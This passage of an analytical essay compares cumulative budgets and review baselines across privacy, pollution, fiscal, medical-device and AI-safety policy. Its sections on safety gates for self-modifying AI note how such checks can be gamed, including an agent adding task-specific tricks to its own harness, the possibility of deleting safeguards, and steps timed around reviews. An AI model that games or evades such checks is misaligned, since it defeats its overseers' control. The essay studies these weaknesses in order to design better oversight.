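The best-developed theory of cumulative budgets comes from *differential privacy*, a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. Suppose a hospital reports 41 patients with a rare disease on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. Anyone who knows that only one patient went home in between can work out that patient's diagnosis, although neither figure reveals it alone.

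The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to each figure. Let x and x′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A publishing method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. A smaller ε means more noise and less leakage. A small positive δ allows for a rare failure of the guarantee.

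Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two standard rules for combining k answers. Under *basic composition* the losses simply add up:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

Under *advanced composition*, k answers that each have loss ε give

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

where δ′ is an extra chance of failure that the publisher chooses to accept. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ′ = one in a million.

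| Answers | Total loss, basic | Total loss, advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 157.7 |

Both rules give valid upper limits, so a publisher can use whichever is lower. With a total budget of 10, the basic rule allows 100 answers and the advanced rule allows 216.

The advanced rule gives a lower total for long series because noise sometimes points an observer away from the truth, so the leaks partly cancel. The first term accounts for the small average leak from each answer and grows with k, while the second accounts for random variation and grows with √k. In this example, the first term becomes larger than the second after about 2,500 answers.

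The advanced rule assumes that the publisher fixes the number of answers and the loss from each in advance, but real analysts decide as they go. An analyst might keep asking until a noisy count passes some threshold, and so stop when the answers happen to have leaked an unusually large amount. To handle this, Rogers and colleagues introduced the *privacy filter*, which checks each request against a budget and ends the analysis before the total loss exceeds it. The simplest filter, as stated in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026), lets an analyst continue while ε₁ + … + ε_t ≤ ε, regardless of how the analyst chose each loss.

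Rogers and colleagues proved that this simple filter is sound, but that applying the advanced formula to the losses actually incurred is not. Their filter grew at the same rate as the advanced rule, but its constants were too large for practical use. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) removed most of that excess. According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), the natural filter can fail in versions of the theory that describe leakage with a curve instead of one or two numbers. After seeing the first answer, an analyst can choose the second question that would then leak most, and the combined leak can exceed the budget.

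Rogers and colleagues also studied *privacy odometers*, which report the running total without stopping anything. They proved that in some cases an odometer's estimate has to be looser than a filter's, because it must be correct at every point where an analyst might choose to stop. The trigger levels of British Columbia's Oil and Gas Commission were also a kind of odometer.

### Apple's daily budget

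In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its customers' devices, but it did not publish the size of the privacy losses. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by decompiling the software, changing its settings and watching what it sent to Apple's servers (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

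Each item had a loss of 1 or 2, within the range researchers commonly use. But the system could send several items a day, and across the four kinds of data Apple first announced (emojis, new words, links into apps and search hints), the loss could reach 16 a day. With a loss of 16, one person's data can make an answer almost nine million times more likely. The software kept a balance for each kind of data and added to it every day, with no limit over the life of the device. By the basic rule, a year of full use adds up to a loss of 5,840.

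That figure is an upper limit on what Apple could have learned, and Apple may have learned less. Apple said that it attached no identifiers to the reports and periodically deleted them. If nobody can connect one day's report with the next, the yearly sum overstates the danger, but customers then depend on Apple's handling of the data rather than the mathematical guarantee.

Apple has since published the figures that Tang and colleagues had to extract. Its overview of the system lists the loss and the daily limit for each kind of data, such as one emoji report a day with a loss of 4. According to the overview, Apple keeps the reports for at most three months. The limits are still daily, so one emoji report a day adds up to a loss of 1,460 over a year.

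### Error budgets for AI that edits itself

An institution can also budget for mistakes. Noise was one reason a step cap and an adoption margin together failed to limit the number of steps. A gate can avoid this problem if its error rate shrinks from one test to the next.

*SGM*, short for Statistical Gödel Machine (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), presents such a gate for AI systems that modify themselves. The original Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are unattainable for most systems that learn from noisy data, so SGM uses statistical evidence instead. It runs the proposed and current versions under matched conditions and accepts the new one only if a confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. A total budget δ, such as 5%, limits the chance that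 it ever accepts an edit that is not an improvement.

The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the chances at each test. SGM therefore gives the kth test a share of the budget δ, with shares that shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds δ. One suitable share is 6δ/(π²k²), because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Another is δ/(k(k + 1)), which equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so only δ/101 remains after a hundred tests.

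*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses slices that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/(k ln²(k + 1)). Each slice is δ/(3.39k ln²(k + 1)), so together they add up to δ. If the constant were 2, a natural first guess, they would add up to about 1.69δ, and a designer who believed the risk was 5% would be allowing 8.5%.

| Slice for the kth test | 1st test | 10th test | 100th test |
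|---|---|---|---|
| 6δ/(π²k²) | 61% of δ | 0.61% | 0.006% |
| δ/(k(k + 1)) | 50% of δ | 0.91% | 0.010% |
| δ/(3.39 k ln²(k + 1)) | 61% of δ | 0.51% | 0.014% |

If δ is 5%, the hundredth slice on the first schedule is about one in 329,000. But with the simplest of SGM's tests, the hundredth test needs only about 3.6 times as many observations as the first to confirm the same gain, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ_k.

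When tests have a maximum length, small real gains become harder to confirm in later tests. A revised version of the SGM paper calculates the chance of confirming a real average gain of 0.1 within 512 observations, each either +1 or −1. The chance is 24% on the first test, 4.6% on the tenth and 1.0% on the fortieth. Even with the best possible test, the chances would be only 62%, 15% and 4%.

Failed tests also use up part of the budget, so a run of bad proposals makes it harder for a later good one to pass. Wu and colleagues reduce this waste by screening proposals with a quick check first and using the budget only for those that go on to a full test.

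The revision also compares SGM with a gate that tests each edit separately at a 5% error rate, using 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds for each setting. When the largest available gains were 0.25, the separate tests accepted at least one worthless or harmful edit in about 4% of runs, compared with 0.15% for SGM, while SGM accepted nearly as many good edits (5.0 per run against 5.4). When the largest gains were 0.1, SGM accepted only 0.3 good edits per run, compared with 1.3 for the separate tests. The evidence from real training is weaker than it first appeared. The 2025 version reported that SGM had certified gains in an image classifier and a simulated lunar lander, but the revision notes that its confidence bounds for those cases are below zero and no longer treats either case as a demonstration of certification.

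An error budget limits only mistakes about the measured score, so correctly certified edits can still worsen anything the score doesn't measure. Sengupta's gate also lets small losses add up, because it can admit an edit whose lower bound is below zero by up to a set tolerance. Sengupta does not prove that the guarantee holds when an agent generates its own proposals and its edits change the data used to judge it. The main software-engineering trials did not use this gate because it took too long to run.

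### The finite-risk dilemma

Error budgets of this kind may force useful change to stop. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that sorts proposed modifications into safe and unsafe. At step n it accepts an unsafe proposal with probability δ_n and a safe one with probability TPR_n (the true positive rate). Scrivens asks for two things at once:

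δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition keeps the total risk bounded. The second ensures that the gate never stops accepting improvements.

The main theorem assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so the gate cannot accept any group of safe ones without some risk of accepting an unsafe one. It also assumes that this risk, δ_n, shrinks at least as fast as c/n^p for some p above 1. Given the overlap and a technical limit on how far safe and unsafe proposals differ, the true positive rate, TPR_n, is at most C × δ_n^β, where C is a constant and β is below 1. The true positive rate may therefore fall more slowly than the risk, but it has to fall. For any p above 1, Scrivens can choose β so that pβ is also above 1. The sum of 1/n^(pβ) is then finite, so the sum of the true positive rates is finite too, and the second condition fails.

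For example, suppose the gate sees one score for each proposal, safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the risks add up to 1, spread evenly across the proposals. If all the proposals were safe, the best possible gate would accept about 9 out of 100, 33 out of 10,000 and 87 out of a million, so increasing the number of proposals ten thousand times would increase the number of accepted changes less than ten times.

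The theorem has an exception for risks that shrink very slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), the rate at which Sengupta's slices shrink. For these risks, the best gate may meet both conditions. But Scrivens also proves a ceiling for any finite number of steps that covers every schedule. The figures of 9, 33 and 87 come from that ceiling, so a slower schedule doesn't improve on them.

The most important assumption is that later proposals are as hard to judge as earlier ones. The revised SGM paper proves a related result, that the expected number of accepted edits is finite if every test uses at most a fixed number of observations and the slices stay within the budget. With 512 observations, its limit on that number is 2⁵¹² × δ, which is far too large to predict when an actual system would stop. Neither result rules out a gate that tests each new proposal for longer than the last, so useful changes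 could continue but would take more and more time to approve.

### A verified region

Scrivens proposes to avoid the dilemma by proving that a whole region is safe instead of judging proposals one at a time. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least a distance m from every obstacle in a set of test scenarios, and that changing the controller's settings by one unit shifts the robot's path by at most L. Any controller within r = m/L of the original is then safe in those scenarios. In one experiment m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was about 0.0073. The gate only has to measure each proposal's distance from the original, and the gate's risk within the region is zero.

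This is a net budget with a fixed baseline. It meets both of Scrivens's conditions because they depend on the number of accepted changes, and a controller can keep changing inside the region forever. But the controller can never get further than r from where it began, so if the best controller lies outside the region, useful changes can't continue past the boundary.

To go further, the designers must verify a new region around the latest version. This replaces the fixed baseline with a rolling one that needs a full check at each move. Scrivens (2026) tried this in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*. On a simulated robot with obstacles, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 over ten regions, as the controller improved its score by steering closer to danger. On a simulated arm without obstacles, the margin nearly doubled. When Scrivens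 added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin fell almost to zero, and in one of five runs the gate accepted six unsafe versions.

In the largest trial, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The distance check accepted 158 of them. The other 42 passed a safety test of ten hostile prompts, and each became the centre of a new region. In total the model moved 234 times the radius of one region. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of the 49 steps it checked, and the final model still failed it. Scrivens could only estimate L at this scale, so the guarantee of zero risk depends on that estimate. It also depends on the prompts, because steps outside each region were accepted using the kind of test that the method was meant to replace.

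### A budget in lines of code

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, set a simpler budget for an agent that rewrites its own *harness*, the code that gives a language model its instructions and tools. In earlier runs without a budget, the agent had added tricks to the harness that worked only for particular tasks, and it was still making large edits at the end. Xu therefore let it add at most 500 lines in the first round, then 441, 300, 159 and 100, for a total of 1,500 lines over five rounds.

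When the agent moved on to a new kind of task, Xu raised the limit to 200 lines and then cut it to 100, bringing the total to 1,800. Xu had a good reason, since a new field may call for new tools. But if every new field adds another 300 lines, only the number of fields limits the total.

Xu's budget counts added lines and lets the agent delete any number. This encourages tidying up, which a gross budget would discourage, but the agent could also remove a useful safeguard without using any of its allowance. The budget doesn't keep the harness near its starting point either. The first version had 49 lines, and the agent could have added ten times that many in the first round. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness grew to 430 lines in the first five rounds and to 524 after the last two.

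### Clean-air increments

Since 1977, US law has set a budget for increases in air pollution above a fixed baseline. National standards limit air pollution everywhere. Where the air is cleaner than the standards require, the Clean Air Act adds a tighter limit so that the air there doesn't slowly become as dirty as the standards allow. This limit is the pollution level at a baseline date plus a fixed *increment*. For fine particles, the increment in the yearly average is 1 microgram per cubic metre in large national parks and wilderness areas, 4 in most other clean areas, and 8 where a state has chosen to allow more growth.

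A company planning a large plant must use a computer model of the local air to show that its emissions, together with all others added since the baseline date, fit within the increment. The reviewer therefore looks at the total, unlike the officials in northeastern British Columbia. Reductions also count toward the budget, so a plant that closes or cuts its emissions makes room for another.

Small sources weaken the limit in two ways. The full review applies to new plants that could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons in 28 listed industries. Smaller plants generally do not need this review, but their emissions count against the increment once the local baseline date has passed, so the total can grow between reviews without anyone calculating it. The local baseline date is usually the day the first large plant in an area completes its application. Any growth in small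 sources before that date is included in the baseline and does not use up the increment.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tried to exempt large plants with small effects. Under a 2010 rule, a plant did not have to calculate the total if it would add less than 1.2 micrograms of fine particles to the daily average. The daily increment in most areas is 9 micrograms, so eight plants that each added 1.19 in the same place would together add 9.52 and exceed the increment, without any of them having to calculate the total. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the exemption after the EPA conceded that the wording left officials no discretion to demand a full analysis where one was needed. In 2018 the EPA issued the same daily figure as non-binding guidance.

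It is hard to say how well the increments have worked, because in many areas they have not had to limit a steady rise in pollution. Average levels of fine particles in the United States have fallen by more than a third since 2000, mostly because of other rules on vehicles, fuels and power stations.

### The PAYGO scorecard

Congress set itself a budget in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO). The White House budget office keeps two scorecards, covering five and ten years, and enters each new law's average yearly effect on taxes or on spending that continues without annual approval. A law that costs $100 billion over ten years adds $10 billion a year to the ten-year card. Savings cancel costs, so this too is a net budget, with a limit of zero. If either card shows a debt for the coming year when Congress finishes its session, the president must order automatic cuts to offset it.

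No such cut has taken effect. Congress has kept some expensive laws off the scorecards, including the 2017 tax cut and much of the emergency spending during the pandemic. It postponed the debt from the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan in December 2021 and again in December 2022. It has also set the balances to zero at least three times, in the budget deal of 2019, in December 2024 and in November 2025. The November 2025 reset removed the debt from that summer's tax and spending law, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Without that reset, Medicare, the health programme for older people, would have faced a cut of about $45 billion in 2026. Congress had also ended an earlier version of PAYGO by setting its balances to zero in December 2002.

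The penalty helps explain this record. Social Security and many other programmes are exempt, and the law caps the Medicare cut at 4%, so the rest would fall heavily on a few programmes such as farm support, regardless of what caused the debt. Members of both parties would rather clear the scorecard than defend such cuts. PAYGO may still prompt members to look for offsetting savings before they pass a law, but Congress has learned that it can ignore the final balance.

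### How budgets fail

A budget that renews, such as Blueberry River's yearly disturbance limit, restricts how fast changes accumulate but not how large their total can become. Renewal can also encourage an institution to make changes sooner, because any unused allowance expires. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that US federal agencies, whose funds usually expire in September, spent about five times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week, and that the computer projects they bought then were of lower quality. Letting agencies carry money over weakens that incentive, but an institution that carries over unused allowance for change may later make a very large change all at once.

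An exemption does the most damage when the budget leaves out whatever is exempted. If small plants needed no permit but a public agency regularly added up their emissions, the agency could still tell how much of the increment was left. If nobody counts those emissions, the air gets worse even though the limit is formally still in force.

Waivers are sometimes necessary because nobody can foresee every emergency, but it matters who can grant them. Blueberry River can waive the disturbance limit that protects it, whereas Congress can waive PAYGO even though the people who will pay the future debt have no vote on it. Setting the balance to zero removes the record as well as the penalty, but a waiver can also leave the amount on record, as the postponements of 2021 and 2022 did, so that a later Congress still has to deal with it.

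Mismeasurement can make a large change look small. The 2017 tax law set most of its tax cuts for individuals to expire after 2025, which lowered its estimated ten-year cost. In 2025 Senate leaders measured the extension of those cuts against existing policy, which included the cuts, instead of existing law, under which they were about to expire. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years measured against existing law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion measured against existing policy. Neither the 2017 estimate nor the existing-policy estimate included the cost of continuing the cuts after 2025.

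Finally, a shared budget can make applicants rush. Clean-air increments mostly go to whoever applies first. Suppose an area has room for 4 micrograms and two companies are each planning a plant that would add 3. Both might prefer to wait two years for cleaner equipment that would add only 2, and then both plants would fit. But a company that waits may find that the other has already used 3 of the 4, so both apply now and only one gets a permit. The air is then almost as dirty as the limit allows, with only one plant built. The state could avoid this by reserving 2 micrograms for each company, but it would have to decide in advance which companies deserve a share, including ones that don't exist yet.

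## Periodic review against an old baseline

In a periodic review, an institution lets ordinary policy changes continue for a set time, then compares its present policy with the starting one and asks whether it would approve the whole change today as a single proposal. Unlike a cumulative budget, which has to record every change as it happens, the review needs only a record of the starting policy and a description of the present one, so it can catch changes that nobody counted.

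The record has to cover how the policy worked as well as what it said. A city that installs street cameras should note how many it started with, who could watch the footage and how long the police kept it, so that reviewers can compare these details ten years later. Software is easier to compare because reviewers can run the old version beside the new one.

Reviewers should vote on the cumulative change before they consider its parts. In the earlier example of three districts, 300 budget changes left every district $100 million worse off, although each change helped two of them. All three districts would vote to undo the 300 changes together, but a proposal to undo any single change would fail two to one, because the two districts that gained from it would vote to keep it.

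The effect of a review also depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. Since 1977, Texas has given most of its state agencies an expiry date, usually twelve years ahead, and an agency closes unless the legislature renews it. The legislature has abolished or merged dozens of agencies this way. By contrast, if a review only produces a report, the accumulated change stays in force by default.

### What a review guarantees

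Suppose an institution caps each step at e, reviews the policy after every K steps, and accepts a displacement of at most D from a fixed baseline. Between reviews, the displacement can still grow by up to K × e. If the reviewers can reverse everything beyond D, the policy is within D of the baseline after each review and never more than D + K × e away. With a cap of 1, a review every 20 steps and a tolerance of 10, those limits are 10 and 30.

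Often the reviewers can reverse only part of the excess. Let ρ be the share they can undo. The excess stops growing once each review removes as much as the steps since the last one added, which happens when it reaches K × e/ρ just before a review. In the worst case, the figures settle at these levels:

| Share of the excess undone (ρ) | Displacement after each review | Displacement before the next |
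|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 30 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 32.2 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 |
| 10% | 190 | 210 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

The last rows assume that the institution keeps approving steps as before. If it refuses every further step away from the baseline until the policy is back within the tolerance, the displacement never exceeds 30, even if the institution can't undo earlier steps. For land that takes a century to recover, the power to stop new permits is therefore worth more than the power to order restoration.

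None of these limits hold if the reviewers make the current policy the new baseline each time they approve it. The tolerance of 10 then applies to each interval separately, and after ten reviews the policy could be 100 from where it began.

### Inflation targets and price-level targets

Central banks face the same choice of baseline. A bank with a yearly inflation target of 2% compares this year's prices with last year's, which is a rolling baseline. If inflation is 3% for ten years, the bank misses its target by only one percentage point each year, but prices rise by 34% instead of 22% and end up about 10% above the intended path (1.03¹⁰/1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.102). Under a yearly target, the bank doesn't make up for past misses, so in the eleventh year it aims for 2% again, starting from the higher prices.

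Under a *price-level target*, the bank has to return to the original path. To do so within five years, it would have to hold prices almost flat, because they are already at 1.344 times the starting level and the path reaches only 1.346 times that level in year 15. That would probably require high interest rates and put people out of work.

Forgiving past misses also creates risk, even when the misses are random. If inflation misses the target by about one point a year, as often above as below, prices after 25 years will typically be about 5% away from the path the target implied. People who save for retirement or sign long leases bear that risk. Under a price-level target, the central bank corrects the misses, so they don't build up.

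In August 2020, the US Federal Reserve partly adopted a policy of making up for past misses of its inflation target. Inflation had averaged roughly 1.4% since the Fed formally adopted its 2% goal in 2012. Interest rates were close to zero, which left little room to cut them in a recession, and officials worried that people would come to expect permanently low inflation. The Fed therefore said it would seek inflation that averaged 2% over time, and that after a long period below 2% it would probably aim for moderately above 2%.

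The bank made no matching promise to aim below 2% after a period above it. A rule that makes up for shortfalls but not overshoots lets prices drift upward over time. Suppose inflation runs at 1.5% for five years, and the bank makes up the shortfall with five years at 2.5%. Inflation then runs at 3% for five years, and the bank returns to 2% for the next five. Inflation averages 2.25% over the twenty years, and prices end up about 5% above a steady 2% path.

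In August 2025 the Fed dropped the make-up strategy. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant, because the inflation that followed soon after the 2020 change was neither deliberate nor moderate. Inflation had peaked at about 7% in 2022. The Fed also thought the 2020 statement relied too heavily on the assumption that interest rates would stay near zero. By August 2025 consumer prices were roughly 9% higher than if they had risen 2% a year from the start of 2020, and neither version of the strategy required the Fed to bring them back to that path.

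Few Americans would have approved that rise in advance, but wages, rents and debts have since adjusted to it, so few would now accept years of flat prices to reverse it. A review should therefore ask separately whether the change would be approved now and whether reversing it would do more good than harm. If both answers are no, the institution can keep the change and still tighten the rules that allowed it.

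### Medical devices that change a little at a time

A company must make a new 510(k) submission to the FDA before it sells a medical device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the company should compare the altered device with the version in its most recent clearance, however many smaller changes it has made since, and make a new submission if the combined effect of the changes crosses that threshold.

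Suppose a pump fails in 2% of uses, a rise of one percentage point would count as significant, and each change adds 0.3 points to the failure rate. (The real rule has no such numerical threshold.) The company can make three changes without a submission to the FDA. The fourth brings the total rise to 1.2 points, so the FDA has to consider the accumulated change. If the company had compared each version only with the one before, no change would have reached the threshold.

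But a clearance resets the baseline. If the FDA accepts the pump, its 3.2% failure rate becomes the starting point for the next series, and after five such clearances the rate would be 8%. The FDA could refuse any of these clearances, but this rule doesn't require the company to add up changes from before the last one.

The company also makes the comparison itself. If it decides the total is still too small to matter, it keeps a record that FDA inspectors may ask to see. Its next submission should also describe the smaller changes if they concern things the original submission would have covered. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) uses the same threshold and tells companies to consider software and hardware changes together, so a company can't count them separately and stay under the limit on each.

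Manufacturers have resisted tighter rules, which would mean more paperwork. The FDA issued an earlier revision in 2011. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), industry claimed that it would increase submissions exponentially, and Congress forced the agency to withdraw it in 2012. Citeline's *Industry Urges FDA To Distinguish Between 510(k) Modification Factors* reported that companies preferred the 2016 draft but still wanted the FDA to explain more clearly how to assess cumulative changes.

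The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for medical AI with a pre-approved plan for updates. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommended testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version. Suppose a program starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each new version may be no more than 3 points below the original and no more than 2 points below the last version. Sensitivity could fall to 89%, 88% and then 87%, but not to 86%, which is 4 points below the original. If it had instead risen to 96%, a fall to 91% would pass the comparison with the original but fail the comparison with the last version.

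Congress also limited how far such updates can lengthen a chain of predicates. When another device uses the program as its predicate, the FDA must compare that device with the version it cleared before any updates under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

### When AI developers reassess their models

A developer that updates its AI models every few weeks has to decide when the updates add up to enough to need a full new safety assessment. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set two triggers. The company would carry out a comprehensive assessment if a model had four times the effective compute of the last one to undergo such an assessment, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of training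 methods.)

Suppose two successive models each triple the effective compute. Neither increase reaches the fourfold threshold, but together they multiply compute by nine, so the second model triggers an assessment. If Anthropic compared each model only with the previous one, neither model would trigger an assessment.

The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic extended it to six after completing one set of evaluations three days late, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The extension is reasonable for any single assessment, but it also doubles the period in which unreviewed changes can accumulate.

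In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the interval as three to six months. Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the reports. They assess the overall level of risk from the company's models, so they can reveal a total risk that comparing each model with its predecessor would not show.

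A review tied to the calendar limits the time between assessments but not the amount of change. If progress becomes twice as fast, six months contain as much change as a year did before. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for such acceleration. One way to reach it is for AI capabilities to advance at double both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace observed without that help, with automated research as a plausible cause. Because this baseline is fixed, comparing against it can reveal gradual change. If progress were 20% faster each year than the year before, no yearly comparison would show a doubling, but after four years the pace would be 2.07 times the original.

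Version 3.0 of the policy described the threshold as fitting two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Fixed dates are harder to reinterpret, but they become outdated. The newer wording requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which gets harder to make as AI does more of the research.

The policy counts a doubling of pace that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so the threshold can apply before the increase is recorded. Models can also reach the threshold regardless of pace if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

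OpenAI has moved away from a numerical trigger. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version covers an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, which leaves unclear whether ten modest, expected gains would count. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans to use tests that it can run at scale and, less often, more rigorous "Deep Dives". These evaluations could catch an accumulated change if OpenAI compared the results with those of the last Deep Dive. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

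### When the baseline goes stale

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the policy under review. Suppose patients at a hospital waited 10 weeks for an operation in 2015 and now wait 16. The hospital has made dozens of small cuts since then, but the population has also aged. If waits at similar hospitals that made no cuts rose from 10 weeks to 14, the cuts probably account for two of the six extra weeks. Without such a comparison, reviewers may attribute all six weeks to the cuts, or none of them.

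A baseline that nobody updates may eventually lose its authority. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to obtain federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress selected them with a formula based on their use of voter tests and on registration and turnout in the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. It renewed the system in 2006 without revising the formula. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula because its decades-old data no longer reflected conditions there. Congress hasn't agreed on a replacement, so the approval requirement has had almost no effect since.

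The dissenting justices argued that conditions had improved partly because the approval system was working. Updating any baseline raises the same difficulty, since current conditions may look safe only because the old standard is keeping them safe.

An institution can reduce the risk by updating the baseline on a fixed schedule and reporting results against both the old and new versions for a while. Reviewers can then see how much of an apparent improvement comes from the new baseline.

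### Dutch nitrogen permits

An old baseline can also be used to justify new harm. In the Netherlands, nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry damages protected heaths, bogs and dunes. European law requires a full assessment of any project that might significantly harm such a reserve. Through *internal offsetting*, a business could subtract the emissions it already had permission for at a site from those of a new project there. In January 2021 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that a project needed no nature permit if its emissions were no higher than that permitted baseline.

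For a business without an earlier nature permit, the baseline was what it had permission to do when European protection of the reserve took effect, which could be as early as 1994. If a later permission allowed less, that became the baseline.

Suppose a farm has permission to emit 1,000 kilograms of ammonia a year but now emits only 600 because it keeps fewer cows. A new barn that brought its emissions to 900 would count as a reduction of 100, although the nearby reserve would receive more nitrogen than it does today. An AI agent judged against an inaction baseline gets a similar credit when it can offset a real change against conditions that no longer exist.

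On 18 December 2024 the Council of State changed its position in two cases, about a plant that processes animal remains and the Amer power station. A business must now judge whether its project might harm a reserve before subtracting any existing emissions. If it might, the business needs a permit. It can still count the old emissions in the full assessment, but only if the reserve doesn't need that reduction to recover. The ruling also covers projects that had relied on internal offsetting since 2020, and the court gave businesses that had already started them until 2030 to obtain a permit.

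This prevents an old permission from offsetting new pollution automatically, but it also makes some improvements harder. A farmer who wants to replace a barn that emits 1,000 kilograms with one that emits 500 may now need a permit. If the province refuses it, the old barn stays in use and the reserve is worse off than it would have been with the new one.

### The Senate's "current policy" baseline

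When the US Senate measured its 2025 tax bill against existing policy instead of existing law, it turned a $3.3 trillion addition to deficits into an apparent saving. The choice also affected whether the bill could pass. Republicans were using a procedure that needs only a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes usually required to end debate, but doesn't allow a bill to increase deficits beyond the years that the budget plan covers. Permanent tax cuts broke that rule when measured against existing law, but not when measured against existing policy, because continuing them then counted as costing nothing in any year.

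Lindsey Graham, the Republican chair of the Budget Committee, said the 1974 budget act gave him the authority to choose the baseline. Democrats objected, and on 30 June 2025 the Senate upheld his choice by 53 votes to 47.

Supporters had a reasonable argument. Most taxpayers would have experienced the end of the 2017 cuts as a tax increase, and official forecasts already assume that many large spending programmes will continue after they formally expire, so treating taxes the same way would be more consistent.

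The problem is that Congress used one baseline in 2017 and another in 2025. Suppose it passes a one-year tax cut with a recorded cost of $100 billion. The next year it makes the cut permanent and measures that change against current policy, so the recorded cost is zero. The cut costs $1 trillion over ten years, but $900 billion of that never appears in any estimate. Either baseline would have recorded the full amount if Congress had used it both times, since a current-policy baseline would have made the first estimate assume that the cut would continue.

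### Timing steps around the review

A proposer who knows the date of a review can make temporary improvements before it. The economist Benjamin Munyan reported in 2015 that foreign banks reduced their borrowing in one US market by an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter, when their regulators measured their debts, and borrowed again soon afterwards. The regulators' figures were accurate for that day but didn't represent the rest of the quarter.

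A harmful step that is hard to undo has the best chance of lasting if it is taken just after a review. By the next review, people may have built homes, signed contracts or trained staff around the change, making it more expensive to reverse.

Random reviews make the first tactic harder. If each step has a 5% chance of triggering a review, the average gap is still 20 steps, but the proposer can't tell when to tidy up. But the earlier guarantee no longer holds, because there is a 36% chance that 20 steps will pass without a review and about a 5% chance that 60 will. Adding a maximum gap, such as 40 steps, restores a firm limit. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional longer tests for AI that improves itself, but they don't settle how much harm a proposer could do by adapting to the timing of those tests.

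### Who chooses the baseline, and who judges

The best time to choose a baseline is before anyone knows which proposals will benefit from it. The Senate chose one while a particular bill depended on it. The FDA's rule makes it harder to choose a baseline to suit a proposal, because the most recent clearance automatically becomes the baseline, although a company can still decide when to seek a new clearance.

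People who would bear the loss also have a claim to set the baseline or to veto changes to it. The province alone couldn't alter the treaty promise that the court used in the Blueberry River case. AI developers, by contrast, write their own safety policies. Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and early July 2026. It keeps earlier versions online, so outsiders can compare the latest with the first. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are barred from owning shares in the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

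Even an independent reviewer may be too used to the present to judge it by an old standard. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated the long decline. He called this *shifting baseline syndrome*. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing grounds.

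A physical record can correct this. The marine ecologist Loren McClenachan measured the fish in old photographs of anglers with their catch in Key West, Florida. The anglers in the recent pictures look just as pleased as those in the earlier ones, but the average weight of a trophy fish fell from about 20 kilograms in the late 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

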